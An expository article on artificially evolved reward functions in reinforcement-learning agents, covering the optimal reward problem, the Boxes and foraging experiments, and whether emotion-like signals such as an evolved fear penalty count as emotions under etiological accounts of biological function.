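# Artificially evolved reward functions and emotion-like signals in simulated agents

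## Why an emotion's history might matter

An artificially evolved reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation a simulated agent meets, and the agent learns to increase that number. No programmer fixes the rule's final form. Agents carry slightly different versions, and over many generations the versions that help agents leave more copies become common. Computer scientists build such agents to get better learning programs and to study how animals acquired their drives. In some simulations, the agents develop a signal that does part of what an emotion does, such as steering them away from predators.

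Several psychologists describe emotions as products of natural selection. On this view, fear is a state that evolved for dealing with danger. Anyone who treats this as a definition has a reason to deny that most artificial systems have emotions, since they learn by training and have no ancestors. That reason does not obviously apply to agents with evolved reward functions, which do have ancestors of a kind.

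Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, built a simulation that makes the question concrete. Prey and predators share a walled, two-dimensional world and learn during their lives how to move in it. Each prey animal inherits from its parent a number, w, that settles how good or bad the sight of a predator is for it. At every step the simulation adds this amount to the animal's reward:

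0.1 × w × s

Here s ranges from 0, when no predator is in view, to 1, when a predator touches the animal. A prey animal with w = −20 and a predator at s = 0.5 receives a penalty of 1 at that step, and it learns to move in ways that bring fewer such penalties. Negative values of w evolved often, but not in every run, and Kanagawa and Doya call them fear.

The simulated animal learned to turn away from predators through a penalty it inherited from its ancestors. The penalty could hardly have come from the animal's own experience of the worst case, since, as Kanagawa and Doya point out, no individual learns from its own death. But this "fear" is also one number in a sum. Whether it counts as fear depends on what fear is, and on one influential family of views, the number's history matters as much as its present effects.

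### Reward, value and fitness

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal. An *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a simulated animal or a character on a grid. Its *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it currently chooses each action in each situation. The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. The prey's penalty is one part of a reward function that also covers eating, moving and seeing other prey.

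A learning agent does not simply chase the next reward. It learns to increase a sum that stretches into the future:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 that arrives two steps from now lowers the present total by 0.81. The *value function* is the agent's learned prediction of this sum. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of the field, give the update rule of one standard method, Q-learning, in which Q(s, a) is the predicted sum after taking action a in situation s:

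new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is what the agent received, plus the best it now expects from the next situation s′, minus what it had predicted. The learning rate α sets how far the prediction moves. If α is 0.5 and every prediction starts at zero, an animal that steps out of cover and meets a predator, at a penalty of 1, lowers its prediction for stepping out to −0.5. A second such meeting lowers it to −0.75. The animal now avoids the open ground before any predator appears.

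Reward and value are easy to confuse because both are numbers that measure how good things are. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) match the reward function to what animal psychology calls primary reward, the kind that evolution builds in, like the taste of food or the hurt of a burn. They match the value function to secondary reward, which an animal acquires by learning what predicts primary reward. The difference matters for inheritance because a newborn in the prey simulation receives its parent's reward weights but starts with a random neural network, so everything the parent learned about avoiding predators is lost when the parent dies.

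*Fitness* is the measure that determines whether agents, or their reward functions, are kept, copied or discarded. It differs from reward, as a small example from Singh and colleagues shows. An agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. To eat, it must open a closed box and take the food at the next step, before the food escapes. Its fitness is the number of times it eats. Suppose its reward function rewards eating and also rates a half-open box above a closed one. In one version of the experiment, no box holds any food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. During that time the agent can earn more reward by opening boxes, but its fitness stays at zero. The learning algorithm uses only the reward, while the experimenter uses fitness to compare reward functions.

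In that example fitness is *explicit*, meaning that the experimenter wrote down a score and ranks agents by it. Kanagawa and Doya wrote no such score. Their prey gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. They die when their energy falls below zero, may die earlier with a probability that depends on their energy and age, and are more likely to reproduce the more energy they have. Fitness there is *implicit*, meaning that it is whatever lets the prey survive and reproduce in that world. Both kinds of fitness involve an inner loop nested in an outer loop. The *inner loop* is learning within one lifetime, where the reward function stays fixed and the policy changes. The *outer loop* runs across lifetimes and changes what, or how, the agent learns.

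### What a heart is for

Whether the prey's penalty is fear depends partly on what the penalty is for. Philosophers of biology have two main ways of answering such questions. Their stock example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Nearly everyone agrees that pumping is the heart's function and the noise is not, but philosophers disagree about why.

On the *etiological* account (from the Greek for "cause"), a thing's function depends on its history. Larry Wright gave the classic version in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) summarises as follows: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept their owners alive to reproduce by pumping blood, not by thumping. Wright meant his definition to apply broadly,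 and it does not mention natural selection. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defends a version that does, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait.

Garson, a philosopher of biology, uses the zebra to show what is odd about explaining a trait by its own effects. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This effect can explain why zebras have stripes today because it occurred in earlier zebras. Their stripes deterred flies, so they left more offspring, which inherited the stripes. An etiological function therefore always requires a line of predecessors in which the same kind of trait had the same kind of effect.

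The *causal-role* account, which philosophers trace mainly to Robert Cummins's 1975 work, defines a part's function as what it now contributes to some capacity of the system it belongs to, regardless of the part's history. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen and nutrients, but its noise does not. A part's function therefore depends on which capacity one is explaining. The noise does have a role if the question is how a doctor can detect a faulty valve by ear. The account also applies to artefacts. A piston has a function in a car's capacity to carry people, and this doesn't require the car to have ancestors.

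The two accounts agree that a normal heart has the function of pumping, but they disagree about hearts that fail. For example, a heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may be unable to circulate enough blood to sustain life. On the etiological account, it still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping, but it performs that function badly. On Cummins's account, it lacks the function because it doesn't pump enough blood, and Cummins accepts this consequence. Many philosophers consider this a flaw in his account because they want to be able to say that a part can malfunction. They also want to distinguish functions from lucky side benefits, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, and the etiological account lets them do this too.

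### Emotions as things that selection built

The etiological account, applied to emotions, gives what this report calls the *etiological definition of emotion*: a state is an emotion of a given kind only if selection favoured earlier versions of it for performing that emotion's function. Almost any biologist would accept that human fear evolved, but the definition also implies that a state without this history cannot be fear.

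Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, start *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (2000) from the idea that a mind contains many specialised programs, each for a different problem, which can interfere with one another. Sleeping and escaping from a lion, for example, require opposite states of the body. They propose that emotions are higher-level programs that switch some of these programs on and others off. On their account, selection would build an emotion only for a kind of situation that recurred many times, had a dependable structure and recognisable cues, required several mechanisms to change together, and reduced an animal's fitness if it responded wrongly.

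Cosmides and Tooby give the example of the fear of being stalked. When someone alone at night notices signs of a predator, their hearing sharpens for creaks and rustles, and less evidence is enough to set off a response. Hunger, thirst and pain recede. The person tries to recall things like where a climbable tree was, and a closet starts to look like a hiding place. Blood moves away from the stomach, the heart speeds up or slows down, and the body gets ready to flee, freeze, hide or fight. Cosmides and Tooby define fear as the program that brings about all of these changes at once, rather than as any one of them.

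These texts leave unclear whether an emotion's history is part of its definition or only part of its explanation. Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, write that "mechanism orchestration is the function that defines the emotions", and they identify emotions with adaptations, meaning machinery built by selection. Taken at face value, this implies that a state selection did not build is not an emotion. But the chapter also says that a characteristic configuration of mechanisms defines the state of fear, and a configuration is a fact about the present. Sznycer et al. (2017), in *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints*, also count emotions by configuration. If a predator and a threatened friendship put attention, memory, physiology and other mechanisms into the same settings, they would speak of one emotion, fear, with two triggers. A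 reader could accept all this and still think that a machine in the right configuration would be afraid.

Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who works on the evolution of emotional disorders, comes close to the definition in a different way. In *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, an essay for the website Emotion Researcher, he observes that the question of what emotions are remains unanswered despite an enormous literature, and suggests asking how they came to exist instead. He answers that they are special states shaped by natural selection, which give an advantage in the kinds of situation where they did so in the past. *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders* (Nesse and Ellsworth, 2009) extends this to whether emotions are pleasant or unpleasant. It argues that negative emotions are useful in situations that lower fitness, where positive ones would be harmful. Nesse offers the question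 of origins as a better one to ask. His answer becomes a definition only if one adds that nothing without such an origin would count as an emotion.

Nesse argues in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that emotions and functions do not match one to one, which complicates the phrase "that emotion's job". One emotion serves many functions, and several emotions can serve the same one. He regards attempts to name *the* function of an emotion as tacit creationism, as if an engineer had designed each emotion as a separate part. He says selection shaped emotions to adjust many aspects of an individual at once in a kind of situation that kept recurring. So the job of fear is better described as "adjusting the animal to cope with danger" than as "making it run".

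One reason to include history in the definition of an emotion is to account for misfires. Tooby and Cosmides give the case of a tree that might hide a leopard. Even if there is a 98 per cent chance that the tree is empty, it is usually better to walk around it, because the detour uses only a few calories and the leopard could kill the animal. A well-adapted animal will therefore fear many empty trees, and on almost all those occasions the fear protects it from nothing. It is still fear, and on the etiological definition this is because selection favoured the state for dealing with leopards, just as a leaking heart is still an organ for pumping because that is what hearts were selected to do. Someone who defines emotions by their causal roles has to find what the useful and useless cases have in common in how the animal works now.

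### The argument against trained-only systems

Cosmides, Tooby and Nesse are writing about evolved creatures. To get from their kind of view to a conclusion about machines takes some further steps, and the argument in its strictest form goes like this:

- **A.** A state is an emotion of a given kind only if doing that emotion's job is its function.
- **B.** A state has a function only if selection favoured earlier versions of it for having that effect.
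- **C.** Selection takes place only where things reproduce, differ from one another, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them.
- **D.** A trained-only system has no such history behind its states.
- **Conclusion.** No state of a trained-only system is an emotion.

In Premise A, an emotion's kind depends on what it is for. Premise B extends Neander's theory of function from organs to mental states. Together, these two premises amount to the etiological definition. Premise C is a claim about what selection is, modeled on natural selection in organisms, where heritable changes to a design spread when they help their bearers reproduce.

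Premise D is about how people make machines. In the simplest case, training repeatedly adjusts the connection strengths of a single network to reduce some error or increase some reward. The network has earlier versions, but no parents and no rivals that left fewer offspring. For example, a household robot might learn by trial and error to avoid the stairs, using a reward function that an engineer wrote. Its value function assigns low values to positions near the top step, which makes the robot turn back. According to premises A to D, this signal is not fear of the stairs, since no ancestor of the robot left more descendants because it had a similar signal.

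The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. It differs from the more common complaint that machines only imitate emotion. In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, for instance, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) hold that large language models can simulate empathy without reproducing the processes that generate emotional experience in people. Better engineering could in principle supply a missing process, but changing a machine's present organisation cannot give it a past. The same reasoning implies that Swampman, an imaginary double of a living person assembled by accident when lightning strikes, has no emotions. But the argument applies only to systems for which D is true, and D looks false for the simulated prey.

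### Five conditions

Five conditions determine whether the prey, or any other agent with an evolved signal, meets the history requirement. They restate premises A to C as things one can check in a particular simulation.

1. **Agents vary in the signal.** If every prey animal had the same w, there would be nothing for selection to work on.

2. **Offspring inherit the variation.** In the prey simulation a child's w is its parent's w plus a random change. The robot's wariness of the stairs fails here, since it would vanish with the robot.

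3. **Some variants leave more copies than others.** Variation that makes no difference to numbers is not under selection.

4. **They do so because of what the signal does, and this explains why the signal is there now.** This is the hardest condition to establish, because a signal can become common for other reasons. Chance alone can carry a neutral variant through a population. A signal can also come along as a by-product of something useful, in the way that, on Tooby and Cosmides's account, the physical damage that stress does is arguably a by-product of the system for fight and flight. The prey reproduce asexually and hand on all their reward weights together, so a particular w could spread merely by sitting in the same animals as an excellent weight for food. Finding that most survivors have a negative w is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. One wants to know that animals with that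 w did better because it kept them away from predators.

5. **The signal does what an emotion does.** A weight that rewards eating could pass every test so far without anyone calling it fear. What it takes to pass this one depends on the theory of emotion. In the survey by Moerland and colleagues, theorists of basic emotions connect fear with a tendency to avoid, and a penalty for seeing predators produces one. Cosmides and Tooby expect much more: a program that resets attention, memory, goals and bodily state together.

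The first four conditions give the signal an etiological function. The fifth makes it the function of an emotion, provided the effect is the same throughout. Selection might spread a signal because it keeps animals moving and so brings them to more food. If the signal also happens to keep them away from predators, it has a function and does something fear does, but avoiding predators is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart, and not its function.

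None of the five conditions refers to feeling, so an agent could satisfy all of them and feel nothing. Cosmides and Tooby call it "a separate question" whether people consciously experience fear when their mechanisms are in the fear configuration. The two researchers do not make subjective experience a requirement for emotion, partly because people sometimes act as if they had an emotion while denying that they feel it. The term *emotion-like signal* is also neutral about feeling. It means an internal signal that does part of what an emotion does. A system with no evolutionary history would not have emotions under the etiological definition, but concluding that it has no feelings would require the further premise that feelings also depend on history.

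## The optimal reward problem

In the prey simulation, agents inherit a penalty for seeing a predator, not for dying, although selection depends only on survival and offspring. An agent could instead be rewarded directly for reproducing, with 1 for each offspring and 0 for everything else. Singh and colleagues call this kind of reward function *fitness-based*. They found that a learning agent can achieve higher fitness if its reward function also covers things that add nothing to fitness directly.

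In an earlier paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), three of the same researchers, Singh, Lewis and Barto, put an agent on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal stopped hunger for one step. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that assigned different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but agents with too strong a preference for not being thirsty drank so often that they ate too little.

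An agent rewarded only for eating can still learn to seek water, because Q-learning gradually passes credit back from a meal to the steps that led to it. But this takes time, and the agent goes hungry meanwhile. With a penalty for thirst, the agent doesn't have to discover that water is useful. The reward function can include the need for water because it is the same in every world the researchers sampled, but each agent has to learn where the water is because its location changes from world to world.

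### The equation

In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues turn this into a general definition:

r⋆ = arg max (r ∈ R)  𝔼 (E ∼ P)  𝔼 (h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩)  F(h)

It is easiest to read from the right.

- h is a history, the full record of what one agent observed and did in its lifetime.
- F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, for instance the number of meals in it.
- A is the agent, meaning a particular learning algorithm with particular settings. A(r) is the same agent when it learns from the reward function r.
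- E is an environment, and ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the agent living out its life there. Chance plays a part, so the same agent in the same environment can have many different histories, and the 𝔼 just before F(h) averages fitness over them.
- P is the distribution of environments in which the agent might find itself. The 𝔼 further to the left averages over these.
- R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and "arg max" picks the member of R with the highest average fitness.

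The result, r⋆, is the optimal reward function, and finding it is the optimal reward problem. r⋆ depends on A, because a reward function that is best for a slow learner may not be best for a fast one. Singh and colleagues also require R to include the fitness-based reward, so the optimal reward function does at least as well as the fitness-based one for the same agent. The definition does not guarantee that it does better.

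The equation nests the agent's search for a good policy (the inner loop) in the search for r⋆ (the outer loop). To score a candidate reward function, a computer samples an environment, runs an inexperienced agent in it for a full lifetime and measures the agent's fitness, then averages the results of many such runs.

### The Boxes experiment

The earlier example of an agent that can earn reward by opening empty boxes comes from the Boxes experiment. Barriers divide its 6-by-6 grid into four rooms, and the two boxes stand in two of the four corners, which makes six possible worlds. A newly opened box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the agent can eat only during the half-open step. An open box has a 0.1 probability of closing at each step, and it contains food again once closed.

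The agents learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.99. Their reward could depend only on whether they were hungry and on the state of the two boxes, which gives seven possible situations. Singh and colleagues assigned values between −1 and 1 to these situations in 54,000 different ways and tested every one. They did this for lives of 10,000 steps with food throughout, and for lives of 20,000 steps with food only in the second half. These are the best reward functions they found:

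| Agent | Boxes | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten | both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten | one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
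| Hungry | one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With food throughout, the best reward function gives a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. In the longer life that value is slightly negative, at −0.01, but every other hungry situation is worse, at −0.05, and only the difference between the two matters for learning. An agent that never opens a box during the foodless half expects −0.05 at every step, a discounted total of −5 with γ = 0.99. An agent that opens one now and one every ten steps afterward expects about −4.6. Opening boxes is therefore worth learning even when they contain no food.

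Singh and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as "play". In the first half of its life, the agent learns the way between the boxes and runs back and forth opening them. When food appears at step 10,000, the agent is already good at getting it, and its fitness climbs at a nearly constant rate from then on. The agent with the fitness-based reward only then starts to learn that opening a box leads to food, so its fitness grows slowly at first.

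The agent with the best reward function also uses both boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, longer than the walk to the other box, so alternating yields more food than waiting. This is probably why the best function gives more reward for eating when both boxes are open. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. Under some of the other reward functions, agents played too much, keeping both boxes open even more of the time and not stopping to eat.

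Part of the benefit comes from how the agent learns. Its predictions start near zero, so a negative reward for hunger soon makes every action it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. Even the best fitness-based function benefits from this, since it gives −0.01 for hunger. When Singh and colleagues fixed the reward for hunger at exactly zero, agents did far worse. These values suit this learning algorithm and its initial predictions, and another learner might need different ones.

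In psychology, an animal has *intrinsic motivation* when it does something for its own sake, as when monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any external reward. *Extrinsic motivation* comes from a specific outcome, such as food. Singh and colleagues conclude that the two differ only in degree. Sex is more closely connected with reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. Evolution can make either rewarding, as long as the behaviour an agent learns as a result improves its reproductive success across many environments.

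### A learner with the wrong model

Singh and colleagues then changed both the learner and the world. A bird on a 3-by-3 grid looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can see it only from the same square. The bird is a *model-based* learner, which means that it estimates from experience where each action leads and plans with those estimates. It plans as if its present observation held everything relevant to the future. But the world is *non-Markovian*, meaning that the past matters too, because a corridor the bird has just found empty is still empty.

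The reward function combined a reward for eating with a reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second reward is 0 for an action last taken one step ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago. In lives of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating caught about 1 worm on average, and birds that moved at random caught about 61. Birds with the best combination, a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on not repeating themselves, caught about 409. The eating-only birds got stuck because their model predicted food in places where they had found it before. Birds with the best combination had the same faulty model, but their reward kept them moving through the corridors.

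### A search without ancestors

The experiments in the 2010 paper, subtitled *An Evolutionary Perspective*, did not evolve reward functions. Singh and colleagues wrote down 54,000 candidates for the Boxes world and scored each one. For the worm world, a program sampled combinations of the two weights, more finely where this was useful. The candidates varied, as the first of the five conditions requires, but none was derived from another, and high scorers were not copied. There was therefore no past selection, which the fourth condition relies on.

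Singh and colleagues describe their equation as a representation of fitness pressure that makes no commitment to any particular evolutionary process. Their experiments are good evidence about which reward functions selection would favour for these learners in these worlds, if it could reach them. They provide no evidence that a population starting from random rewards would reach them. A useful reward function might be rare, or might arise and then disappear by chance.

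Testing every candidate reward function is also slow, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that the method does not scale. Other researchers have used genetic programming, which breeds new reward functions from existing ones, or gradient methods that adjust the reward during the agent's life, such as the one in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010).

### Why limits matter

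The equation does not explain why a reward for something other than fitness should help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such a reward makes up for limits in the agent. To test this, they let the bird in the corridors see the worm from anywhere and varied only how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting position, the bird needs to look 8 steps ahead to find the reward for eating. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they compared a reward only for eating with the best mixture of rewards for eating and for not repeating itself.

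The mixture made no difference at depth 0, where a bird doesn't plan and so acts randomly whatever its reward. It also made no difference at depth 8 or more, where the bird could plan its way to the worm from anywhere and the reward for eating was already the best possible. At the depths in between, it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. For example, a bird that can look only three steps ahead sees no reward in any direction when the worm is five steps away. If it is also rewarded for doing what it hasn't done recently, it keeps moving until the worm is within range.

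Another of their experiments produces something close to an emotion-like signal. A room in the middle of the grid covers two squares that the agent can't tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating learns a faulty model of this dark room, so it keeps entering and leaving by the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues allowed the reward function to include a term for how wrong the agent's recent predictions had been in a given situation. The best reward function gave this term a strongly negative weight, and the agent took the longer route around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the eating-only agent and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoided the room. An observer might say that the agent was afraid of the dark, although its reward function contains no term for darkness.

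The reward function tuned for the dark room also worked fairly well in a world where a large fan blew the agent back. With it, the agent earned 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 when rewarded only for eating and 0.0806 with a function tuned to the fan. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration that such rewards can carry over to other environments.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than its designer's goal. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about people, made by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels in 2006. If people fully understood how the world works, the best utility function for evolution to give them would be "maximise the expected number of your descendants". Because they don't, it helps if they also value intermediate things like eating and having sex. The prey's penalty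 for seeing a predator fits this pattern.

### Shaping

Engineers have often added extra rewards to help agents learn, a practice called *shaping*. It can go wrong, because the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and never finish the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe form. Choose any function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives each state a number, and add this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

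γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long life, nearly all of these terms cancel. The γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next, which is discounted by γ. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. The best policy therefore doesn't change, and the extra reward affects only how quickly the agent finds it.

An optimal reward function has no such restriction, and in the experiments of Singh and colleagues it needed to be free of it. They point out that shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial predictions, which it eventually unlearns. In the Boxes world with food only in the second half, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted until the food came. For the bird that cannot see the worm, shaping would not help even at the start. The bird gets stuck by following the policy that is best according to its faulty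 model, and shaping doesn't change which policy that is, so the bird needs a reward that permanently changes what it is trying to do.

### Giving agents fitness itself

Some researchers have gone the other way and written a reward that copies fitness as closely as possible. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, start from the cost of running two loops. They add that when many agents evolve together, each one's behaviour changes what is good for the others, so an evolved reward function would be chasing a moving target. Their alternative, Evolution via Evolutionary Reward (EvER), has no outer loop. At each step an agent receives

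r = sum of k over all agents alive

where k is the proportion of its genes that it shares with each of them, including itself. An agent with one living identical relative and one that shares half its genes receives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. At its last step it also receives a discounted total of the same quantity for all the time after its death. No animal could have such a signal. Abrantes and colleagues say that the reward is "given by God" and possible only in a simulation.

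Abrantes and colleagues tested this in a grid world where agents gather food, attack one another, and give birth to identical copies once they have stored enough food. In a run with a modified, denser version of the reward, the agents at first attacked everyone they met, including relatives. With more training, they learned to recognise their relatives and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on to the family.

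In a separate comparison with the plain reward, Abrantes and colleagues trained agents with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples many policies and shifts towards the ones that score best. EvER produced larger populations with longer lives than CMA-ES did, and when EvER and CMA-ES families shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. This is limited evidence against evolution because, as they acknowledge, CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where the other agents are also learning.

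Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, apply the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can give up c of its own payoff to give the other player b. A selfish player never helps. They add the other player's payoff to an agent's reward, multiplied by h, the proportion of genes the two agents share. Helping then changes the agent's reward by hb − c, so it is worthwhile when hb is greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives. If c is 1 and b is 2, an agent should help players that share more than half its genes.

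In their experiment, 64 agents, each with a different set of six genes, learned separately how to treat each opponent. The agents could tell opponents apart but couldn't see their genes. They learned to cooperate at about the degree of similarity that Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added term, they never cooperated.

These results are compatible with those of Singh and colleagues. A reward that copies fitness is one member of R, and it can work well without being the best one for a limited learner. Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward is always aligned with fitness but not guaranteed to be optimal. The agents in EvER have parents and offspring, but their genes only identify relatives and encode neither the reward nor the policy. An old agent that lets its grandchildren eat it learned to do so from a reward that the researchers wrote. On the etiological account, selection has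 given that behaviour no function.

### Happiness as an optimal reward

If reward functions make up for an agent's limits, some puzzling features of human feeling may have the same explanation. People get used to good fortune quickly, and they judge what they have against what they think they should have. In *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan asked whether an agent would learn better with a reward function that has these features. Theirs is a weighted sum:

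reward = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q) + w₃ (r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task itself, such as 1 for being at the food. The second term subtracts Q, the agent's current prediction for what it has just done, so the boost from an unexpectedly good outcome shrinks as the agent comes to expect it. The third term subtracts ρ, an *aspiration level* that the designer sets. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and ρ that earned the most task reward in a given world, much as Singh and colleagues had searched for the reward function that produced the highest fitness.

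In a 7-by-7 grid where an agent could stay at the food once it found it, agents with only the comparison term collected an average of about 2,097 units of task reward over 2,500 steps. Agents that learned from the task reward alone collected about 1,322, and agents with only the expectation term about 1,447. When reaching the food moved the agent to a random square, so it had to keep finding its way back, agents with only the comparison term again did best, earning about twice as much as either of the other groups. The expectation term was more useful when combined with comparison in worlds where food was harder to reach or moved around.

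The explanation is much the same as for the hungry agents in the Boxes world. With the aspiration level ρ at 0.95, an empty square gives −0.95, so every square the agent has visited looks bad, every new one looks better, and this dissatisfaction makes the agent explore. If the aspiration level is too high, everything looks bad and the agent learns a poor policy. With a level of −0.1, the agent earns 0.1 on any empty square and may never look for the food.

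To describe these results in terms of happiness, Dubey and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's momentary happiness is the reward it receives from the whole formula. On this assumption, agents with only the expectation term get a small lift from their first few visits to the food and then return to a steady level. Agents with only the comparison term are unhappy early in life and become happier once they have learned to find food. Dubey and colleagues report that, across their simulations, agents with these features learn faster but are less happy.

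A rival proposal, *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015), defines happiness as the prediction error in the Q-learning rule, which is the difference between what the agent gets and what it had predicted. An agent that has perfectly learned a world without chance then has a happiness of zero, even if it eats well. The experienced comparison agent is neutral under this definition but content under the previous one.

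## Reward functions found by genetic programming

*Genetic programming* is a method of breeding computer programs. It can be used to breed reward functions because a reward function is a small program that takes in some facts about a situation and returns a number. Reward functions bred this way descend from earlier ones, unlike those in the Boxes experiment.

### Breeding a reward function

A researcher first chooses which quantities a program may use and which operations may combine them. For the agent that Singh, Lewis and Barto put on a grid with food and water, the quantities could be h (1 if the agent is hungry, 0 if not), t (1 if it is thirsty, 0 if not) and x (its column number). The computer then builds a first generation of programs by adding and multiplying these quantities and some constants at random, and most of these programs are useless.

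The computer then scores each program as in the optimal reward problem, by the average fitness of inexperienced agents that learn from it. High-scoring programs become parents. In *crossover*, the computer replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of another. Suppose two parents are

(−0.01 × h) + (0.02 × x)

h × (−0.04 × t)

The first makes hunger slightly unpleasant, but it also pays the agent for standing on the right-hand side of the grid, whether or not there is food there. The second penalises a hungry agent for being thirsty, but not for being hungry. If the second program takes the place of the useless half of the first, the child is

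(−0.01 × h) + (h × (−0.04 × t))

This program gives −0.01 to an agent that is only hungry and −0.05 to one that is hungry and thirsty, the same values as the best reward function Singh, Lewis and Barto found. *Mutation* changes a program at random, for instance turning 0.04 into 0.07 or t into x. The computer scores the new generation, picks parents again, and continues until the scores stop rising.

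These reward functions vary, pass on their pieces, and differ in how many copies they leave, so they appear to meet the first three conditions for an etiological function. The fourth condition, that a piece spread because of what it does, still needs checking. For example, the useless term 0.02 × x could survive for many generations because it is in the same program as a good penalty for hunger.

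*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) introduced this way of finding rewards. Other researchers had already evolved reward functions, but not as programs in an unrestricted language. A shorter paper, *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), gives results for the food-and-water grid. It uses PushGP, which breeds programs written in the language Push. *Genetic Programming with Push* (Spector) describes Push as made for programs that evolve. A Push instruction takes its inputs from stacks, one for each type of data, and leaves its result on a stack. The language has almost no grammar, so a program usually still runs after one piece is cut out and another pasted in.

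Niekum first let the programs use only hunger and thirst, as the earlier exhaustive search had. The evolved reward function gave agents higher fitness than the best one from that search, which could choose only from a fixed set of values. He then added the agent's two coordinates. This slowed progress for about ten generations, because there were many more possible programs, but the final reward function was slightly better. The coordinates may have helped because food and water are always in corners, so an agent's position is informative in every world.

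Niekum also tested whether irrelevant inputs would disrupt the search. He added two random whole numbers between 0 and 4 in one run and four in another, which slowed progress only a little. These were early results in a very small domain, but they show that selection can help decide which facts a reward should depend on, a choice otherwise made by a human designer.

### Five signals from foraging worlds

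If evolution can pick out useful facts about food and water, it might also pick out more abstract ones. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) asked which kinds of information best complement an agent's perceptions, and whether these resemble the information that emotions carry. They took their method from Niekum, Barto and Spector.

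The agents hunted prey in several grid worlds, and their fitness was the amount of prey they caught. They perceived only part of what mattered, much like the bird that could see a worm only from the same square. In one world, a fence became harder to cross each time the agent crossed it. In another, the value of the prey changed with the season. The agents learned by prioritized sweeping, a model-based method that updates the predictions that most need revision first.

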